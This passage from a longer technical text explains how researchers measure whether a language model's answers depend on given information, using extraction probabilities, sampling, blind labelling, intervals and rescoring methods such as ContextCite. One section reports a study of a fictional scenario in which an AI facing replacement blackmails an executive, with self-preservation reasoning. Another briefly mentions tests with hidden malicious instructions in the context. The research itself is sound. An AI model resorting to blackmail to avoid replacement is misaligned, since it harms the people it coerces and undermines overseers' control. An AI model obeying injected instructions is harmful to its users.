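A model's decoding rule can determine whether information appears at all. Suppose a model has memorised a passage of 50 tokens and gives each one a probability of 0.9 once the previous tokens are in place. Every token ranks first, so greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time. A single sample reproduces it with probability:

p = 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give a formula for the number of independent samples n needed to see a passage at least once with probability q:

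n ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

A researcher would need to draw 446 samples to have a 90% chance of seeing the passage at least once. With only twenty samples, the chance would be about 10%, and the researcher would probably conclude that the model hadn't memorised the passage. Greedy decoding would lead the researcher to conclude that the same model had memorised it.

Sampling can also produce a passage that greedy decoding misses. Hayes and colleagues describe a passage where Pythia 12B ranked each of the first 36 tokens of the continuation as most likely but the 37th as second most likely, so greedy decoding produced a different text. Sampling produced the exact passage 16.2% of the time, so 14 samples would be enough for a 90% chance of seeing it.

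Researchers can calculate the probability that a model will generate an exact passage without drawing samples. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this from token scores for 200 books and 14 models. They gave a model 100 consecutive tokens from a book and read the probability of each of the last 50 in a single pass. The product of these 50 probabilities, once adjusted for the decoding rule, is the probability of generating the last 50 tokens given the first 50. In this study, the rule kept the 40 most likely tokens at each step and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1.

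This is teacher forcing, which gave misleading results in the tests of edited facts. It works here because the product includes every token's probability in the continuation, so an unlikely first token lowers the result. Other wordings also don't matter, because the researchers are interested in this exact text. Hayes and colleagues checked the calculation by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the observed frequencies matched the predictions.

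Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the probability of its continuation was at least 0.1%. To test this threshold, they calculated the same probabilities for books published after the models' training data ended. In one such book, no passage had a probability above one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Ordinary predictable prose is therefore very unlikely to meet the threshold.

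Higher thresholds instead measure how easily someone could obtain the text. For Llama 3.1 70B, continuations with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book, while those with a probability of at least 50% covered 43%.

Calculating the probability of an exact continuation misses copies that differ by a word or a punctuation mark. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Llama model reproduced the exact continuation of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* with a probability of 0.143. Adding two nearly identical versions raised the total to 0.358. There are too many possible variants to score them all, and estimating a total probability of 0.1% reliably by sampling could take about 100,000 continuations per passage. The paper's method instead searches for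 the most likely continuations and adds up the probabilities of those close to the original. This gives a minimum for the total probability and takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

### When holding information bears on using it

None of these results alone shows what a particular answer depended on. In the Volvo example, the probe's ranking suggests that Gemma encodes the right manufacturer, even though the model would usually answer "BMW". If someone added a document naming Volvo Buses and the model then gave that answer, the earlier probe result would not show whether the model had relied on the document or recalled the fact.

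Evidence that a model did not already hold a piece of information helps show that it used the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains a random ten-digit booking code and the model repeats it. Without the prompt, the chance of writing that code would be about one in ten billion, so the answer almost certainly depended on the prompt. Similarly, for memorised books, a long passage that would be extremely improbable without training on its text is strong evidence that the model used that text. The passage doesn't show which copy the model learned from, since famous passages appear in many places. Phi 4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but it still gave high probabilities to quotations from the King James Bible in one such book.

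Token scores can also measure use directly when the output is an exact string. A researcher calculates the string's probability with the information present, p₁, and without it, p₀. A difference means that the output distribution depends on the information. If p₁ is larger, the share of the string's appearances that depend on the information is at least:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If a notice raises the probability of the complete answer "Lyon" from 0.2 to 0.8, at least 75% of the "Lyon" answers given with the notice would have been different without it, since (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75. This calculation doesn't show which individual answers those are, and it applies only to the exact string "Lyon".

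A removal test may also find no effect because the model holds information that its answer doesn't reveal. If a probe can recover the office's new address only when the notice is present, the model has taken in the address, even if removing the notice doesn't change its answer. A different question or decoding rule might then produce an answer that contains the address. This possibility matters when deciding whether a model could reveal a private address, even if no answer sampled so far contains it.

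## Sampling continuations with and without the information

To find out whether a model's answers depend on a piece of information, a researcher can let the model write many answers with it and many without it. The forty answers in the parcel example were a small version of this method. A full version has five steps:

1. Write down what will count as a sign of the information before generating anything.
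2. Prepare prompts that differ only in the information. One contains it, one lacks it, and one contains a false replacement.
3. Sample many complete answers to each prompt with the same decoding settings.
4. Label each answer without knowing which prompt produced it.
5. Report the difference between the rates, with its uncertainty.

For the parcel, the criterion might be that the answer tells the user to send it to Lyon. An answer can meet this criterion after any opening and any amount of reasoning, so the researcher doesn't have to guess where the city will appear or supply an opening that the model might never have written.

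The researcher still has to choose some cutoffs when sampling. A limit of 30 tokens may stop the model before it names the city, while a rule that accepts any mention of Lyon gives longer answers more chances to pass. The researcher also has to decide how large a difference matters. With 10,000 answers per condition, a rise from 50% to 52% would be statistically clear but would affect only one answer in fifty. Fixing these choices in advance stops the researcher from trying several rules and keeping the one that gives the largest difference.

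### Building the prompts

Deleting the notice also shortens the prompt, which could itself affect the answers. A notice of similar length about something else, such as a broken lift, controls for this. The replacement prompt changes the new address from Lyon to Lille. If "Lille" then almost entirely replaces "Lyon" in the answers, the model is following the notice's content rather than just reacting to its presence.

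A replacement has to change every copy of the information. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave six open models questions with retrieved passages, changed a value such as a year throughout the passages, and generated a new answer. If the model repeated the original value, they concluded that it had answered from its training. In their first version they did not change the titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029. Between 31% and 95% of the answers they had attributed to training came from prompts where the original value was still visible in a title or in the question. Fixing this roughly halved the rates at which models repeated the original value, to between 1.2% and 15.7%.

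The result also depends on how much the replacement differs from the true value. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B kept to the original value in 4.6% of cases, compared with 8.2% for changes of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for changes of 120 to 200 years. Researchers should therefore report how they chose their replacements.

The criterion needs a category for unexpected answers. In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered value, then the original one, with a note that the source seemed wrong. These answers clearly depend on the passage, but a rule based on which value appears can't classify them.

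### Labelling without seeing the prompt

Judges make mistakes, but these do limited damage if they are equally common in every condition. Suppose a judge accepts a share s of the answers that meet the criterion and wrongly accepts a share f of those that don't. If the true rate is p, then:

observed rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

observed difference = (s − f) · (p₁ − p₀)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the true rates with and without the information. With s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, a true difference of 0.20 appears as 0.17. Error rates that are the same in both conditions make a true difference look smaller, but can't create a difference where there is none.

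Unequal error rates can create a false difference between the conditions. A judge who has read the notice may count "our new premises" as Lyon, but wouldn't do so without the notice. If this raises the false-positive rate f from 0.05 to 0.15 in one condition only, a difference of 0.10 appears even when no answer in either condition meets the criterion. The judge should therefore see only the answer and the criterion, although an answer that begins "According to the notice" still reveals its condition.

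It also helps to ask the judge what an answer recommends rather than where the recommendation came from. Abbas and colleagues had three people read the altered passages and the answers, then decide whether each answer came from the passages or from the model's memory. The majority disagreed with the automatic label on 20 of 116 answers. In 18 of those, the majority chose memory even though the answer gave the altered value, usually with an objection to it.

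### How many answers are enough

With n answers per condition, an approximate 95% interval for the difference between two observed rates is:

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 · √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

Suppose the city appears in 60% of answers with the notice and 40% without it:

| Answers per condition | Interval for the difference of 0.20 |
|---|---|
| 20 | −0.10 to 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
| 400 | 0.13 to 0.27 |

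Results from twenty answers per condition can be compatible with both a very large effect and no effect. If the true rates were 60% and 40%, a study with 20 answers per condition would detect the difference about a quarter of the time, and one with 100 per condition would detect it about 80% of the time. Halving the width of the confidence interval for the difference takes about four times as many answers.

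Large effects need far fewer answers. In the parcel example, "Lyon" appeared in 18 of 20 answers with the notice and 1 of 20 without it. The formula above gives an upper limit of 1.01 for the difference between these rates. That is impossible, and it happens because the approximation is poor when rates are close to 0 or 1. Wilson intervals, which Abbas and colleagues use for their rates, are more accurate for such rates. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two rates gives an interval of 0.58 to 0.93 for the difference, so twenty answers are plenty here.

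These intervals apply to one prompt, so a hundred answers about one parcel don't show how the model treats other notices. For estimating an average over many questions, one answer to each of 1,000 questions is usually more informative than 1,000 answers to one question, though single answers can't show which questions the information affected. Researchers who draw several answers per question should treat the question as the unit of uncertainty, as Zhou and colleagues did when they calculated their intervals by resampling whole questions.

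Sampling is a poor way to study rare outputs. If an output doesn't appear in 100 answers, its true rate could still be about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that a private address appears in fewer than one answer in 10,000 would take about 30,000 answers, none of them containing the address. Token scores take much less computation here if the address has one exact form.

Sampling can also miss weak influences. If 50 of 100 answers name Lyon in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.14 to 0.14. The researcher can report that any effect is probably smaller than 0.14, but not that the notice had no effect. A small difference also doesn't show that the model failed to encode the address, since a model can encode information that doesn't show up in its answers.

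### Unlikely openings and similar answers

The start of a reply can be only loosely connected with its result, as an experiment designed for another purpose shows. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) wanted models to practise on more varied solutions during training. For each maths problem, they ranked the model's possible first tokens, forced the reply to begin with one of the top twenty, and let the model write the rest as usual. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

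| Model | Probability of first token, rank 1 | Probability of first token, rank 20 | Correct answers, rank 1 | Correct answers, rank 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.653 | 0.000013 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.974 | 0.0000038 | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemma4-31B-it | 0.995 | 0.0000003 | 96.7% | 96.6% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the token at rank 20 was about 50,000 times less likely than the one at rank 1, yet starting a solution with it lowered accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. The largest fall across nine combinations of model and problem set was 6.3 points. The low-ranking tokens included "Convert" and "Initially", which are good ways to begin a solution.

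A document could change a model's preferred opening from "To" to "Initially" and produce a large divergence at the first token, while the final answers stayed almost the same. Comparing complete sampled answers avoids this false alarm.

Kim and No measured average accuracy, so different openings may have led to correct answers on different problems. The openings also contained little information about the solution, and a first token that is itself an answer, such as "Yes", would matter far more. The pattern didn't hold for the base version of Gemma4-31B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy fell from 70.0% at rank 1 to 55.3% at rank 20, so its first token better predicted the outcome.

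### Sampling from inside the reasoning

Comparing complete answers shows whether information affected the result, but not where in the reasoning it did so. To find where, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (*Thought Branches*, 2025) cut a reasoning trace after a chosen sentence and sampled many continuations from that point.

The researchers first gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model answered each question 100 times in each condition, and the researchers kept 40 questions where it chose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint. For each question, they picked one reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

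Macar and colleagues then removed the hint from the prompt and inserted the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time. The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, whereas it should have jumped at one sentence if the hint had worked through a single decisive step. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint slightly biases many choices about what to recall and when to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

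Some of this rise would occur without any hint. By its last sentences, a trace that concludes in favour of B will lead most continuations to B, whatever produced the trace. The gradual climb is more informative, because it suggests that a reader looking for one suspicious sentence may not find any. Some of the selected questions may also be unaffected by the hint. With 100 answers per condition, chance alone could push up to about 8% of unaffected questions past the 10-point cutoff.

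The same method can test information that first appears in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which an AI system learns that a company will replace it and finds compromising emails about the executive responsible. They took traces that ended in blackmail, resampled from each sentence 100 times, and compared the outcomes when the new sentence had a different meaning. Since a model often restates a deleted idea later, they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. A model's stated reason may therefore have little influence on its decision, although the researchers caution that their test can't rule out self-preservation as an internal motive.

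They also compared ways of changing a trace. Handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns had little effect on blackmail rates. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. So if a researcher replaces part of a model's reasoning and sees only a weak effect, the reason may be that the model was unlikely to write the replacement text.

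Sampling 100 continuations from every sentence of a 100-sentence trace takes 10,000 continuations. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation as the method's main limitation, and they consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

### Rescoring one answer

Another approach is to generate one answer and calculate how probable that same text would be if parts of the prompt were missing. This takes less compute than sampling new answers, because a model can score an existing text in a single pass but needs a step for every token it generates.

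ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced, applies this to long prompts. It divides the context into sources, usually sentences, and removes random subsets of them. Let vᵢ be 1 if source i remains and 0 if it doesn't, and let f(v) be the probability of the original answer with the remaining sources. The method fits a linear formula:

ln[f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d

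The weight wᵢ estimates how much source i supports the answer. Because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, the fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, which reduces the number of subsets it needs. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences. In tests where a malicious instruction hidden in the context had changed the answer, ContextCite gave that instruction the highest weight more than 95% of the time. It is therefore a good way to find a single source with a strong influence.

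The word-deletion test by Jiang and colleagues is also a form of rescoring. For an original response R of m tokens, the influence of word k in the prompt is:

Δₖ = (1/m) · |log P(R | prompt without word k) − log P(R | full prompt)|

Rescoring measures how the probability of one fixed text changes, while sampling measures how often the model gives a certain answer in any wording. The two results can differ greatly. Suppose a response has 300 tokens and deleting a word lowers its average log-probability per token by 0.1, the cutoff that Jiang and colleagues use. The total falls by 30, which makes that exact response about ten trillion times less likely, but the model may still give the same answer every time in slightly different words.

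The cutoff can also miss a change that reverses the recommendation. If deleting the notice lowers the probability of "Lyon" from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves the other 299 tokens unchanged, the average log probability per token falls by only 0.007. Rescoring also keeps the original reasoning fixed, so it misses any effect the notice had on that reasoning.

Jiang and colleagues also generated new responses after erasing the vectors that the model had stored for one word. They chose the word with the highest rescoring influence among those that the model classed as irrelevant. On GSM8K, the final answer changed for 23.0% of the questions where they did this, and stayed the same for the rest despite the word's high rescoring influence. Erasing these vectors is weaker than deleting the word, however, because the word may already have affected the vectors for later tokens in the prompt.

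Abbas and colleagues compared scores that take little compute with labels from newly generated answers. They measured how well each score separated answers that followed an altered passage from answers that kept the original value. They used AUROC, the probability that a score correctly orders a random pair of answers, one of each kind, so 0.5 is chance.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ContextCite, Qwen2.5-7B only | 0.51 |
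| Rescoring with one passage removed, six models | 0.54–0.67 |
| Change at the disputed value when all passages are removed, average of six models | 0.79 |

To use the last score, the researcher must know which token to read. When Abbas and colleagues instead scored every number in the answer, the figure for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. This is another instance of the position problem.

Removing a passage and replacing it test different things, so these results don't simply show that rescoring fails. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. For those 191, replacing the passage changed the answer, but removing it might not, because the model could produce the original value without it. A low removal score and a successful replacement can both be right, so the full procedure includes both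 conditions.

The same ambiguity affects a criticism of ContextCite and three related methods. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared models before and after training on some of the material in the prompts. After training, the methods often ranked the passages differently, and could give a supporting passage a low score because the model no longer needed it. Trinh and colleagues consider this a fault, since a user may want to keep the passage as evidence. Under the behavioural definition, a low score is correct if removing the passage wouldn't change the answer. Trinh and colleagues propose checking these methods by measuring how accurately the model answers with no context, with the full context, without the top-ranked passages, and with only those passages.

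### When a token score is good enough

A token score can replace sampling when the output has a fixed form and the score covers nearly all the ways of giving the answer. This works well for a one-word reply from a short list, provided the listed options hold almost all the probability and the model doesn't reason first. It also works well for an exact string, such as a memorised passage or a booking code.

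In other cases, the researcher can test the score on a sample of questions. In a study with 2,000 questions, drawing 20 answers with the information and 20 without it for every question would take 80,000 answers, but doing so for 100 randomly chosen questions would take 4,000. The sample must include questions where the score indicates no effect, or the researcher cannot find effects that the score misses. As a related check, *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports both the fall in the original response's log-probability and the similarity between that response and a new one generated without the top-ranked segments.

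Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of the rate for one question, so it is better to group questions with similar scores and compare each group's predicted effect with the effect measured by sampling. If the score will be used to make a yes-or-no decision, the researcher should choose the cutoff on half of the subset and measure its errors on the other half. Even if the cutoff produced no errors on 60 questions, its true error rate could still be about 5%.

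The check should also reflect how common the effect is. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, answers that kept the original value were so rare that at most 45% of the answers flagged by their detector were real cases. If missing a case costs c times as much as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when:

share of flags that are correct > 1 / (1 + c)

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally harmful, the share must exceed 50%, so the detector would do more harm than good. If a missed case is five times as harmful as a false alarm, a share of 17% is enough.

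When only the average effect matters, the sampled subset can also be used to correct the estimate from token scores. Suppose that estimate is 12 percentage points over all 2,000 questions. On the 100 sampled questions, the average effect is 11 points based on token scores but 17 based on the generated answers. Adding this 6-point gap to the original 12 gives a corrected estimate of 18 points for the whole set, and its uncertainty depends mainly on how much the gap varies between questions. The correction applies only to that model, prompt format and type of question, so changing any of them requires a new sample.
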